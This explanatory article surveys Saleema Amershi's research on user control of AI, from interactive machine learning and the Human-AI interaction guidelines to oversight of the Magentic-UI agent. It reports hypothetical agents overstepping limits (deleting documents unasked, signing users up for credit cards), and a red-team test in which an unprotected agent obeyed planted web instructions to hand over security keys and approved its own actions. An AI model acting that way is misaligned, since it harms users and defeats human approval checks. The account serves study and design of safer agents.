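# Saleema Amershi on human control, correction and appropriate reliance on AI

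## Who is Saleema Amershi, and why did she want users to be able to correct machine learning?

Saleema Amershi is a computer scientist at Microsoft who works on human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design them to suit people. Since 2009 she has argued that people who use an AI system should be able to see what it has learned, correct it, dismiss it and take over from it, and that they should rely on it only as much as is warranted. Her reasons are practical, since every AI system makes mistakes and its developers cannot foresee everything users will want from it. Most of her research is joint work, so interviews are often the best guide to her own views.

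Amershi grew up in Vancouver and went to the University of British Columbia planning to become a mathematics professor, but her computer science courses changed her mind. There she built intelligent tutoring systems, which at the time depended on huge probability networks that experts tuned by hand. She told the Microsoft Research podcast (2020) that she took up machine learning to escape the hand-tuning, found its tools hard to use as well, and moved into human-computer interaction (HCI) to make better ones. Her doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, Amershi (2012), *Designing for Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning*, covers systems for classifying images, controlling access on social networks and sorting computer network alarms. After three internships at Microsoft Research, she joined its machine learning group as its first HCI hire, and by her account her colleagues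 took a while to understand her role. She later led the Human-AI Experiences team, which worked on responsible AI, and is lead author on the 18 Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction, published in 2019. According to her Microsoft biography, she is now a founding member of the company's AI Frontiers lab and heads its Magentic team. The team builds AI agents, including the open-source Magentic-UI, that use a language model and tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks.

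Her early work concerns a simpler kind of system, the classifier, which sorts things into categories, such as pictures that show a cat and pictures that don't. A person collects examples and labels each with the right answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts a model until its answers mostly agree with the labels, so nobody has to write out the rules. Mistaking a dog for a cat is a false positive, and missing a real cat is a false negative. Making the classifier stricter usually means fewer false positives but more false negatives, and the right balance depends on the use. On the Microsoft podcast, Amershi gave the example of face recognition used to log on to an account, where a false positive lets a stranger in, while a false negative only means the owner has to log on another way.

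The correct label can depend on what someone is trying to do, and the developer may not know what that is. In a 2018 interview, Data Stories' *Human-Driven Machine Learning with Saleema Amershi*, Amershi asked the two hosts whether a lion counts as a cat, and one said yes while the other said no. An app that keeps your pet cat away from your shoes doesn't need to recognize lions, but an image search for cats might need to include them, and might need to include Garfield too.

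### Taking the expert out of the middle

*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), to which all four authors contributed equally, describes the older way of building a model, in which users influence the system through machine learning practitioners. The practitioners collect data, choose which features of it the model will use, pick an algorithm, tune its settings, test the result and start again. The people who know the subject supply data and comment on results. In one example, practitioners grouped protein structures for biochemists. They would compute a grouping and hold a meeting, where the biochemists would object that two proteins did not belong together or that a cluster was too small. The practitioners would then adjust the settings for the next meeting. Rich Caruana and his colleagues, frustrated by the pace, eventually wrote algorithms that let people look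 through many groupings in one sitting.

That later version is interactive machine learning: training in which a user gives input, sees the model change at once, and corrects it in small, quick steps. Amershi and colleagues distinguish it from the older workflow by three properties of the model's updates:

- They are rapid, because the model changes as soon as the user gives input.
- They are focused, in that only a particular aspect of the model changes.
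- They are incremental, meaning that no single update changes the model drastically.

Together these let users connect what they see on the screen with what they have just done. In the older workflow, many things change between versions, so someone who dislikes the result has little idea which change caused it. Crayons, the 2003 system with which Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen brought the term into HCI, shows the loop in its simplest form. The user paints a few strokes on a photograph to mark, say, a hand and its background. Crayons trains a classifier on those pixels and immediately redraws the whole picture, divided into hand and background. If the edges of the fingers are wrong, the user paints a few more strokes there and looks again. Users can do this without knowing anything about machine learning, because they only need to see where the picture is wrong.

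The system also influences the user. The 2014 article describes a professional cellist who was training a gesture recogniser for a musical instrument and discovered from its errors that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. Students using the same software learned to give cleaner examples, and some changed their goals to fit what it could learn. Amershi and her three co-authors insist on testing with real users because a simulation with ready-made labels leaves out these effects on the user.

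By 2018 Amershi no longer liked the term "interactive machine learning". She said on Data Stories that nearly all machine learning is interactive to some degree, since somebody always has to gather the data or set the parameters, and nobody gets it right the first time. She worried that a separate name let people think they only had to consider the human in "interactive" systems.

### The CueFlik experiments

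Amershi's early experiments used CueFlik, a research system for web image search that James Fogarty and three co-authors had introduced in 2008. Someone who searches for "stereo" may want only product photos, which is hard to express in keywords. In CueFlik, the user marks some pictures that fit and some that don't, and the system re-ranks the results. The user can then apply the same "product photo" concept to other searches, such as "phone" or "car".

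CueFlik scores each picture by dividing its distance to the nearest accepted example by the sum of that distance and its distance to the nearest rejected example. A picture at distance 1 from the nearest accepted example and 3 from the nearest rejected one scores 1/(1+3), or 0.25, and ranks above a picture equally far from both, which scores 0.5. Distance is a weighted sum of differences in hue, saturation, brightness, edges, shape and texture. Because the user might care about colour or shape, CueFlik learns the weights from the examples, seeking ones that pull examples of the same class together while keeping the examples as a whole spread out.

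In the 2008 study, showing users only the best and worst matches during training had worked better than showing the full ranked list. But those matches closely resemble pictures the user has already labelled, so labelling more of them gives the system little new information. In *Overview-Based Example Selection in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* (2009), Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues tried two ways of choosing a more varied sample. One method chose pictures one at a time, each as different as possible from those already chosen and as typical as possible of those remaining. The other spread its choices along the main dimensions on which the pictures differed. Each method had two versions, with and without similar pictures alongside each choice. They compared these four "overview" interfaces with the best-and-worst display, and all five showed the same number of pictures.

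Twenty volunteers used all five interfaces, training one easy and one difficult concept on each, with up to four minutes per concept. A printed sheet showed ten target pictures. The researchers kept these out of the search results and recorded the average rank the trained concept would have given them among roughly 1,000 pictures, so a lower number is better.

| | Overview interfaces | Best-and-worst display |
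|---|---|---|
| Average target rank, best model reached | 128 | 149 |
| Average target rank, final model | 178 | 223 |
| Time to best model | 108 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Time to final model | 197 seconds | 176 seconds |

The overviews led to significantly better models, both at their best and at the end, and people reached the best model about as quickly. The improvement seems to have come from variety, since the versions that padded the display with similar pictures did worse than those that didn't. The difference between the first two rows is more telling, because it shows that people on every interface trained a good model and then made it worse. With the overviews, they continued for an average of 89 seconds after reaching their best model, and the targets fell about 50 places in the ranking. One participant noticed that "as I kept going it did worse". People could not easily tell when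 to stop, and CueFlik gave them no easy way to return to an earlier model.

In *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2010) objected that earlier research had mostly treated the user as someone who answers the question "what class is this object?" They wanted users to try a label, see how it affected the model, and change their minds. So they added undo and redo, let users remove examples, and built a history view from which users could return to any recent model. This view showed each model's top-ranked pictures and a graph of its estimated reliability.

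In a later summary, *Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2011) report that people used the revision tools in 68% of the tasks where they were available, and ended up with better models in the same amount of time. The 2010 abstract limits this finding to difficult concepts. One participant said that working without revision "felt a little like typing on a keyboard without a backspace key". The other addition, the history view, took people more time and extra actions without improving their models. Its graph plotted an accuracy estimate from a standard technique that leaves out one labelled example at a time and checks whether the rest predict it correctly. Participants treated this estimate as a score to raise. One admitted wanting "the graph to go up" instead of looking at the results.

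*Power to the People* blurs this distinction by crediting the better models to the revision tools and the history view together. The 2011 account is more useful. Being able to undo their actions helped users, but a measure of quality they did not fully understand drew their attention away from the pictures. Revision did not solve the original problem, because models still got somewhat worse towards the end in every condition.

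### "People, not oracles"

Much machine learning research had assumed that users would willingly label whatever the system asked them to. In active learning, the system picks the examples it is least sure about and asks for their labels, and researchers call whoever answers the "oracle". The method needs fewer labels to reach a given accuracy, which is useful when a company pays people to label data all day. Amershi and her three co-authors argue that it suits ordinary users badly. Their main evidence is a 2010 experiment that one of them, Maya Cakmak, ran with two colleagues, in which people taught a robot new concepts by showing it examples. When the robot asked a constant stream of questions, it learned faster, but people found the exchange annoying and one-sided. Their mental models of what the robot knew and how it learned also got worse. Some said they had begun to "turn their brain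 off" or had lost track of what they were teaching.

Losing track of what the robot has learned matters more than the annoyance, because a teacher who has lost track will struggle to notice when the robot has learned the wrong thing. In the same research, robots that asked questions only some of the time learned as fast as the one that asked constantly, and people preferred them. People liked it best when the robot waited for them to say "do you have any questions?"

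People break the oracle's rules in other ways. In several experiments, users who trained a simulated agent by giving it rewards gave more praise than blame. An agent that tries to collect as much reward as it can over time may then avoid finishing its task, because finishing ends the praise. In another study, users were supposed to reward only what the agent had just done, but they also rewarded objects they wanted it to pick up next, such as an empty bowl. They had no proper way to give this guidance, and when the researchers changed the software to accept it, the agent learned significantly better.

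More control is not always better, and the article also describes failures. One system let people ask a text classifier why it had filed a message under a certain topic, then adjust how strongly it associated particular words with that topic. Most participants made their classifiers significantly more accurate, but all of them ran into difficulties. They had thousands of words to choose from, and adjusting one could change the classification of seemingly unrelated messages. Transparency also had mixed results. When Stephanie Rosenthal and Anind Dey tested what to show people labelling data, accuracy was highest when people saw enough context and the system's current prediction, but not how uncertain that prediction was.

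### Will people make the effort?

On the 2020 Microsoft Research podcast, Amershi said people will take the time to correct a system, provided they understand what they gain by steering it and the controls are easy. She called the idea that most people won't bother a "myth". The 2014 article had made a similar point more cautiously, drawing on research into why people write macros and spreadsheet formulas. People do such work when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort. With those conditions, her claim is fairly modest, and it is hard to test unless someone specifies beforehand how easy and how beneficial the steering has to be.

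There is some support for each condition. On the film recommendation site MovieLens, users who learned how their ratings would help other members rated more films than users who did not. The site also let people ask for a film like a given one "but less violent", and 89% of participants in a study liked the feature. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 20 people taught a system soccer tactics by acting them out and describing them, and 18 found it easy to correct what the system had learned. Amershi herself told Data Stories that she is often reluctant to rate things on Facebook, Netflix or Pandora because she can't tell what they will learn from her ratings and has no way to correct what they get wrong.

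Most of this evidence, though, comes from people who had agreed to take part in a study. The CueFlik volunteers had set aside about 90 minutes, so their effort is weak evidence that someone who just wants to find a picture would do the same. The CueFlik results suggest that the problem may be less users' willingness to help than their lack of a way to tell whether their effort is helping. Participants could end a task whenever they felt their concept had stopped improving, and on average they kept working for about a minute or more past their best model.

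Amershi also suggested on the 2020 podcast that people who have controls become part of the process, and so are more accepting when a system breaks down. However, *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), an online experiment with 153 participants, found that asking people for feedback lowered both their trust in a system and their impression of its accuracy. Giving feedback may have made them notice errors that were already there, in which case the lower trust might be justified. Either way, designers should not expect a correction button to make users more forgiving.

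## What should people be able to do when an AI system is wrong, and when should they rely on it?

Amershi says some AI errors are unavoidable. A model is by definition a simplification of the world, she said on the Microsoft Research podcast in 2020, and the algorithm that trains it selects rules that do well overall, even if they get some kinds of case wrong. She thinks developers should still debug their systems carefully, but should also list the likely failures and give users a way to cope with each. She deliberately calls these problems "failures" because teams give "issues" lower priority, and nobody wants to release a product with a known failure.

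Her face-recognition example shows why better engineering doesn't fully solve the problem. The login system scores how closely a face matches the owner's and lets in anyone whose score reaches a threshold. Suppose the owner scores between 70 and 100, depending on the light, and strangers score between 20 and 80. A threshold of 81 keeps out every stranger but sometimes rejects the owner, while a threshold of 70 always admits the owner but sometimes lets strangers in. Because the ranges overlap, no threshold prevents both errors. Since letting a stranger in is the worse mistake, the designer should set the threshold high and give the owner a fallback, such as a password.

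### The guidelines, applied to an email filter

In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) turned this attitude into 18 guidelines for "AI-infused systems", their name for products whose AI features are directly exposed to the user. The traditional design advice to keep software consistent and prevent errors is hard to follow when the same input can give different results for different users, or after an update. Writing for designers under the same title, Vorvoreanu, Amershi and Collisson (2019) say that an AI system will inevitably be wrong or uncertain at times, and that five of the guidelines cover how it should then behave.

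The table shows the eleven guidelines that matter most for control and reliance. The example is an imaginary email filter that sorts messages into "Important" and "Other" and has just put a new client's message in "Other".

| Guideline | In the email filter |
|---|---|
| G1: Make clear what the system can do | An introduction explains that the filter sorts incoming mail by importance |
| G2: Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | It warns that some important messages will end up in "Other" |
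| G7: Support efficient invocation | The user can ask the filter to sort a folder it has skipped |
| G8: Support efficient dismissal | The user can close the sorted view and see all mail in one list |
| G9: Support efficient correction | One click moves the client's message to "Important" |
| G10: Scope services when in doubt | When its confidence is low, the filter leaves a message in the main inbox or asks the user |
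| G11: Make clear why the system did what it did | A link shows that the message went to "Other" because the sender was new |
| G14: Update and adapt cautiously | One correction doesn't rearrange the whole inbox |
| G15: Encourage granular feedback | The user can mark single messages as important while reading |
| G16: Convey the consequences of user actions | A note confirms that this client's mail will go to "Important" from now on |
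| G17: Provide global controls | Settings let the user exempt certain senders or limit what the filter reads |

The other seven guidelines cover timing, relevance to the user's current task, social norms, social biases, memory of recent interactions, learning from the user's behaviour, and telling users about changes.

People confused G9, G15 and G17, so the team reworded the last two. In an email filter, correcting an error (G9) recovers one message, giving feedback (G15) helps the filter do better next time, and a global control (G17) changes how it treats all mail. Real filters often lacked some of these. One that the team's participants examined had a help page warning that mistakes would happen, but the filter didn't show when its decisions were uncertain or explain them, and its only setting was on or off. Another filter let users mark messages as important, but one participant found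 the effect of doing so unclear.

### How the team made and tested the guidelines

Amershi and colleagues began with 168 recommendations from research papers, articles on design and industry guidance. They grouped these into 35 concepts, then dropped those that were too vague to design for (such as "build trust"), too specific to one kind of product, or not particular to AI. That left 20 concepts. Eleven team members then each spent an hour looking for examples of them in AI products. The team merged, split and dropped some of the concepts, and ended up with 18.

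The team dropped "informing the user when to take control" as a separate candidate after finding few applications of it and deciding that it was a case of G10. This is a reasonable way to shorten a list, but the two ideas are different. A filter can follow G10 by leaving a doubtful message where it is, without alerting anyone. The team was also judging the idea by how often it appeared in products that mostly sorted, searched or recommended things, where users rarely have much to take over. They left out some other advice, such as that a system should be especially conservative at the beginning, because a designer can't check it by looking at the screen.

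In the main test, 49 people with experience in HCI each examined an AI feature of a product they knew, looking for places where it applied or violated each guideline. They covered 20 popular products, two in each of ten categories. After the team had removed duplicates and misunderstandings, 785 examples remained:

- 313 applications
- 277 violations
- 89 neutral cases
- 106 judgments that a guideline did not apply

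Participants found applications or violations of nearly every guideline in every category. The exceptions were G10 in social networks and G14 in activity trackers, which some participants said were hard to judge in a single session. Three guidelines stood out as relevant but often violated, as products frequently failed to show how well they worked (G2), explain what they had done (G11) or offer overall control (G17). The team then reworded nine guidelines, and most of the 11 experts they consulted preferred the new wording for eight of the nine. Five of the experts still found G1 and G2 somewhat hard to tell apart.

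This is good evidence that practitioners can understand the guidelines and apply them to many kinds of product. The total of 785 makes the evidence look a little stronger than it is, because the form asked for examples of every guideline and participants earned more for illustrating them with screenshots. A more serious limit is that a violation counts as evidence that a guideline is relevant, but doesn't show that fixing it would help users. The guidelines can also conflict. For instance, a complex model might learn well from users' behaviour but make it hard to tell them what effect a particular action will have. Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*, which announced the set, therefore warns against treating it as a simple checklist.

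In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (2023), Li, Vorvoreanu and two colleagues, including Amershi, came closer to measuring effects on users. They surveyed 1,300 people online, with a separate survey for each guideline. Each participant read about two fictional products that were identical except that one followed the guideline and the other violated it. Some participants read that both products worked well most of the time, and others that both worked well only sometimes. Everyone rated the products for things such as trust, usefulness and how in control they felt, and then chose one.

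In the 16 of 18 surveys that worked, 87% of the participants whose answers counted (904 of 1,043) preferred the product that followed the guideline. For G9, 56 of 60 chose the presentation software that let them edit its suggested layouts. For G17, 58 of 65 chose an email filter that let them mark contacts as important. Opinion was more divided on G4, about showing relevant information, where 26 of 66 preferred the product that violated it. Some of those 26 worried about privacy or didn't want the software to narrow their options.

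The survey on G2 failed. It compared a product that introduced its suggestions as designs "you might like" with one that introduced them as designs "you will like". Of 60 participants, 22 could not tell the two products apart ("Are you trolling me?" one asked), and another 20 noticed the wording but didn't take it as a sign of how well the product worked. The 2019 paper's main example of G2 done well is a music service that uses the phrase "we think you'll like". Most users probably won't see a phrase like that as a warning, though designers may.

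Nobody in these surveys used either product, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that reading a scenario can't replace everyday use. The comparisons also rather favored the product with the extra feature, since most people will choose the one with an edit button if two products are otherwise the same. The results show what people like and how they expect to feel, but not whether they would catch more of the system's mistakes. For G11, 64 out of 65 people preferred the product that offered explanations, and they also trusted it more, though the scenario only said that an explanation was available and didn't include one. Li and colleagues worried that people might trust a system merely because it offers explanations, even uninformative ones.

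### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting right output is under-reliance. On the Microsoft Research podcast, Amershi gave the example of a doctor who overestimates a clinical recommendation system, relies on it too much and harms patients. She counts the doctor's mistaken expectations as a failure of the system, even if the model works exactly as its developers intended. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, a page of advice on G2, gives a similar example of judges who over-trust AI advice on sentencing, and adds that under-trusting a system that is right can also do harm.

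Amershi hopes that people and machines can make up for each other's mistakes. She said they have different "error regions", meaning they tend to go wrong on different cases. Suppose a doctor and a system each misjudge 10 patients out of 100. If they misjudge the same 10, the system adds nothing. If only 2 patients are on both lists, a doctor who always knew whose judgment to follow would be wrong about just those 2. But a doctor who always followed the system would still be wrong about 10. Knowing the system is 90% accurate doesn't help much, because the doctor needs to know which patients it is likely to get wrong.

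Amershi doesn't expect documentation to teach people this, since nobody reads it. She suggested showing examples of what a system can do and giving people controls they can adjust. She and two colleagues had already tested both ideas.

### An assistant that is wrong half the time

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built an imitation of an Outlook inbox with a scheduling assistant. The assistant highlighted sentences that looked like meeting requests and offered to put the meeting in the user's calendar. People in a pretest had expected it to be about 75% accurate, so the researchers deliberately made it right only half the time. There were two versions, which made different mistakes on the same number of emails:

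| Results on 20 emails | Few missed requests | Few false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 10 | 10 |
| False positives (highlighted, but not a request) | 8 | 2 |
| False negatives (missed requests) | 2 | 8 |

The researchers tried three ways of preparing people before they used the assistant: a gauge that showed the assistant's accuracy as 50%, a table of example sentences with the assistant's decision on each, and a slider for choosing between more and fewer detections.

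The first study recruited 150 people, of whom 116 passed an attention check. The gauge showed that the assistant was right half the time. People who saw it put the assistant's accuracy at about 68%, compared with 79% for those who didn't. The gauge helped, but their estimates were still too high. The examples made people feel that they understood the assistant better, and the slider made them feel more in control.

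In the second study, 400 recruits dealt with the 20 emails, and 325 passed the attention check. People judged the version with few false alarms to be 58% accurate and the other version 71%, and they were less willing to use the one with few false alarms. The researchers had expected people to prefer it, as designers commonly assume they will. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the effort of recovering from each mistake. Ignoring a wrong highlight takes a moment, while a missed request means reading the email carefully and scheduling the meeting by hand. In Amershi's face-recognition example, a false alarm is the worse error, so which error a designer should avoid depends on how the system is used.

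Preparing people raised acceptance only in the version with few false alarms, from 4.6 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale. The slider had the clearest effect and the gauge a weaker one. The examples had no significant effect, though with only about 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed one. None of this changed how accurately or quickly people handled their email.

So the experiment gives some support to Amershi's confidence in controls and less to her confidence in examples. But it measured whether people would tolerate the assistant, not whether they relied on it appropriately, and making people happier with a system that is wrong half the time is not obviously good. The slider result is also a little uncomfortable, because each participant apparently got the version the study had assigned, wherever they set the slider. They may have been responding to a feeling of control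 without having any.

### Do explanations help people notice errors?

One hope is that explanations will help users notice when an AI system's reasoning makes no sense and reject its answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), and the result was discouraging. Amershi wasn't involved in the study, but it included Dan Weld and Besmira Nushi, two of her co-authors on the guidelines.

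Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening, had around 100 in each group. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The researchers chose examples on which people and the AI system were about equally accurate. In earlier studies, the AI system had usually been much more accurate, so people would have done best just to follow it. Some participants worked alone, some saw the system's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation was either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the LSAT answer.

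On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the system alone was 84% accurate. People who saw the system's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Amershi hopes for this kind of gain when people and systems make different mistakes, and it appeared in all three tasks. Adding an explanation made no significant difference (88% on the beer reviews). On the beer reviews and the LSAT, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the system's mistakes there were easier to spot.

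Explanations written by a human expert didn't solve the problem, since they did no better on the reviews. The researchers also tried showing the case for the second most likely answer whenever the system's confidence was low. People then agreed with the system less often when it was unsure, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. Even with a reason to doubt the system, they still had to work out the right answer for themselves.

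This complicates G11 but doesn't refute it. A user who finds that the email filter has hidden a client's message already knows it made a mistake, and an explanation can help prevent the next one. Bansal and colleagues studied people who didn't yet know whether the system was right. In that situation, an explanation can persuade people to accept the system's answer.

### Over-reliance on generative AI

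Research on language models has produced similar results. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance and can increase it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), however, cites evidence that explanations do reduce it if they are easy to digest. The difference may depend on how much work an explanation saves. People may use one to check an answer if that is much quicker than doing the task themselves. Highlighting a few words in a beer review saves little work, because you still have to read the review to know whether they are representative.

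Citing sources seems a more promising way to reduce over-reliance than explaining answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large controlled experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People over-relied less when the model cited sources or when its explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent. This makes sense, since users can check sources outside the model, and inconsistencies give them a reason to check.

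*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) identifies two other common approaches: getting users to consider the evidence for themselves, for example by asking them to decide before they see the AI's answer, and showing them how certain the model is. The most useful test of such remedies is probably an experiment with 400 people that *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also describes, because it looked at appropriate reliance as well as over-reliance. Participants answered LSAT questions or estimated quantities from images, with advice from a language model. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlights on the words the model was uncertain about, and advice that implied the answer without stating it.

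All three reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the experiment but mostly failed to improve appropriate reliance. A warning can make people more suspicious of every answer, so they reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. In some conditions, participants also became more confident after relying on the model badly.

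## How can people stay in control of AI agents that carry out long tasks?

An email filter makes one small decision at a time, which the user can usually see and reverse. An AI agent may work for minutes or hours, making hundreds of choices that nobody looks at, and some of its actions are irreversible, such as sending a message or paying for a ticket. The 2019 guidelines include making AI systems easy to dismiss and correct, but it is often too late to correct an agent after it has spent the money. The user needs to know what the agent is about to do in order to catch mistakes before it acts.

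In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), a group of eight that includes Amershi, explain why this is hard. Drawing on research into how people talk to each other, they argue that user and agent need common ground, a shared understanding of the goal and of how the agent will pursue it. The agent's plans must match what the user expects, but the agent doesn't have to understand things as a person does. They divide the difficulties into twelve challenges. Most of the examples below are hypothetical, but ChatGPT produced the chart of simulated data.

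| Information flow | Challenge | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to user | What can the agent do? | ChatGPT charts simulated data instead of a public dataset, because its coding tool can't reach the internet |
| | What is it about to do? | An agent clearing disk space deletes project documents without asking |
| | What is it doing now? | An agent that can't get data from a website starts filing a freedom of information request |
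| | Were there side effects? | An agent booking a flight also signs the user up for a credit card to get a better deal |
| | Was the goal achieved? | The user has to check a 100-page literature report that may contain invented references |
| User to agent | What should the agent achieve? | An agent plans a business trip as a vacation, far from the meetings |
| | What preferences should it respect? | An agent puts private data in a shared document |
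| | What should it do differently next time? | An agent fixes the bug the user pointed out and introduces another |
| Both directions | How can the user verify what it does? | A software fix also removes an unrelated feature |
| | How can it be consistent? | The same request produces a chart from real data one day and from the model's memory the next |
| | How much detail is right? | An agent asks about tone and length before every routine email |
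| | Which past interactions should it use? | A research assistant has years of conversations to draw on, few of them relevant |

A user can't check what an agent doesn't report, but reporting everything also makes checking harder. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that runs someone's social media accounts and sends a notification about every draft and schedule change. In one notification, the agent mentions that it has moved a post, which will now coincide with a sensitive industry event. The user misses this among dozens of other updates, and the post causes a backlash.

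They suggest that an agent should ask before doing anything expensive, irreversible or likely to go against the user's preferences, and otherwise perhaps go ahead. It should also give more detail about steps the user wouldn't expect, but this requires it to judge what would surprise that particular user.

### Booking a shuttle with Magentic-UI

Amershi's team tried to build these ideas into a working agent called Magentic-UI. She is the last of 20 authors on the paper that presents it, *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). The system is a team of agents led by the Orchestrator, which makes a plan and assigns the steps to agents that browse the web, write code or handle files. The user counts as a member of the team, so the Orchestrator can assign steps to them too.

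Mozannar and colleagues describe an employee who needs a shuttle to work the next day. The employee types the request, and Magentic-UI proposes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary English. It doesn't start until the employee accepts the plan. Before accepting it, the employee corrects the link to the booking site and clarifies the pick-up spot. The agent might not have guessed either, and they are much easier to fix now than after it has spent several minutes on the wrong site.

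Once work starts, the screen shows the agent's browser live, next to a log of its actions. The employee wants a different seat, so they interrupt the agent, select the seat in the same browser and hand back control. The agent can also interrupt the employee, for example to ask about alternatives when something is unavailable. When it reaches the payment page, it asks the employee to enter their payment details and approve the booking. Meanwhile, the employee has started a second task, a summary of new research papers. Afterwards, they review the agent's actions to check that it booked the right shuttle, and save the plan to reuse later.

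The approval step comes from an action guard, a check that holds an agent's risky or irreversible action until the user approves it. Developers label each type of action in advance, and the label determines what happens:

- If the action is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, the user has to approve it.
- If it is never irreversible, such as scrolling, the agent goes ahead.
- If it may be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model looks at the particular case and decides whether to ask the user.

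The language model's judgment matters a lot in the last case, because so much on the web happens through clicks. A click can open a timetable or buy a ticket, and if the model misjudges a click that buys a ticket, the user never sees a prompt.

The team also tried 24 attacks on Magentic-UI, including fake update pop-ups and web pages with planted instructions for the agent. None worked with the default protections, which include keeping the agent in an isolated environment without the user's saved logins. With the protections switched off, the agent followed planted instructions to hand over private security keys. It also logged in to its own interface and approved its own actions, so requiring approval is only useful if the agent can't give it.

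### Did the controls help?

The main tests date from April and May 2025 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini, which are now old models. One test used GAIA, a set of questions that can require web browsing, reading files or writing code. Magentic-UI, working alone with GPT-4o, completed 30.3% of 162 GAIA questions. To estimate what a person could add, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user as well. This simulated user had no tools, but it could see a human-written plan for solving each question and was told to guide the agent without giving away the answer. Completion rose to 51.9%, and the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks.

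The simulated user helped more than this suggests, because it also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agent didn't produce one. Those answers could account for most of the total gain of just under 22 percentage points. A simulated user with a stronger model but no extra information raised completion to 42.6%.

Mozannar and colleagues call these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, since real people can step in whenever they like. That seems too optimistic, because real people also misread things, approve plans they haven't studied, and rarely have a worked solution in front of them. By July 2025, other systems were scoring up to 80% on GAIA's separate test questions, so a better agent would probably have helped more than a well-informed user.

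Twelve people then tried Magentic-UI for an hour each. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting every tuna appetizer from a recipe site, and working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The system scored 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, but only five participants wanted to use it frequently. Many edited the plans, usually to add their own preferences. Half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a cart, though participants did want to approve payments. Some accepted results they doubted. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

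*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Amershi co-authored, gives error counts for what appear to be the same sessions (the tasks and several quotations match). Participants could edit the plan, watch the browser and take over at any time, but the result was still wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

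The team then built a display to make errors easier to see. It lists what a correct answer requires, whether the agent met each requirement, and what the agent assumed, such as which breed of dog the user meant. Twelve new participants judged finished tasks, half of which had wrong answers, using the old display for some and the new one for others.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
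| Wrong answers that people accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The counts in the table follow from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. People identified wrong answers faster with the new display, but they didn't identify more of them, and they were more confident in their mistakes. Twelve participants are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a better log will lead to appropriate reliance. In an earlier round, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps had looked reasonable. The researchers conclude that describing and summarizing an agent's steps creates an "illusion of accountability".

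### Two arguments for keeping people involved

Mozannar and colleagues give two main reasons for human involvement. First, current agents make mistakes and attackers can manipulate them, so a person should be there to help and to catch errors. Second, people will still need to be involved when agents become more capable and reliable, to preserve "human agency".

The first argument weakens as agents improve, and they have improved quickly. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested agents on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on popular websites. A system built on Magentic-One and Magentic-UI completed 67% of the tasks, and a single agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 83%. That was in June 2026, and stronger models have come out since. These scores are only a rough guide, because reported results can differ widely even for the same model. For the largest of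 Microsoft's Fara1.5 models, the paper reports 72.3% on this benchmark, while Microsoft Research's announcement, *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5*, reports more than 90%.

An agent that fails one task in six still needs somebody to check its payments. But it is less clear that people improve results by getting involved in everything, especially if they accept nearly half of the wrong answers. So the argument for human involvement is now strongest for actions that are costly or irreversible.

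But some failures have little to do with the model's skill. The correct aquarium price depended on the day of the visit and whether the family lived in Washington State, which no model could have worked out from the request. Participants also changed their minds, for instance by adding food to the order after seeing the menu. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore expect user review to stay important as models improve. A better agent could ask better questions or remember where the user lives, so this need for review may also shrink, but more slowly.

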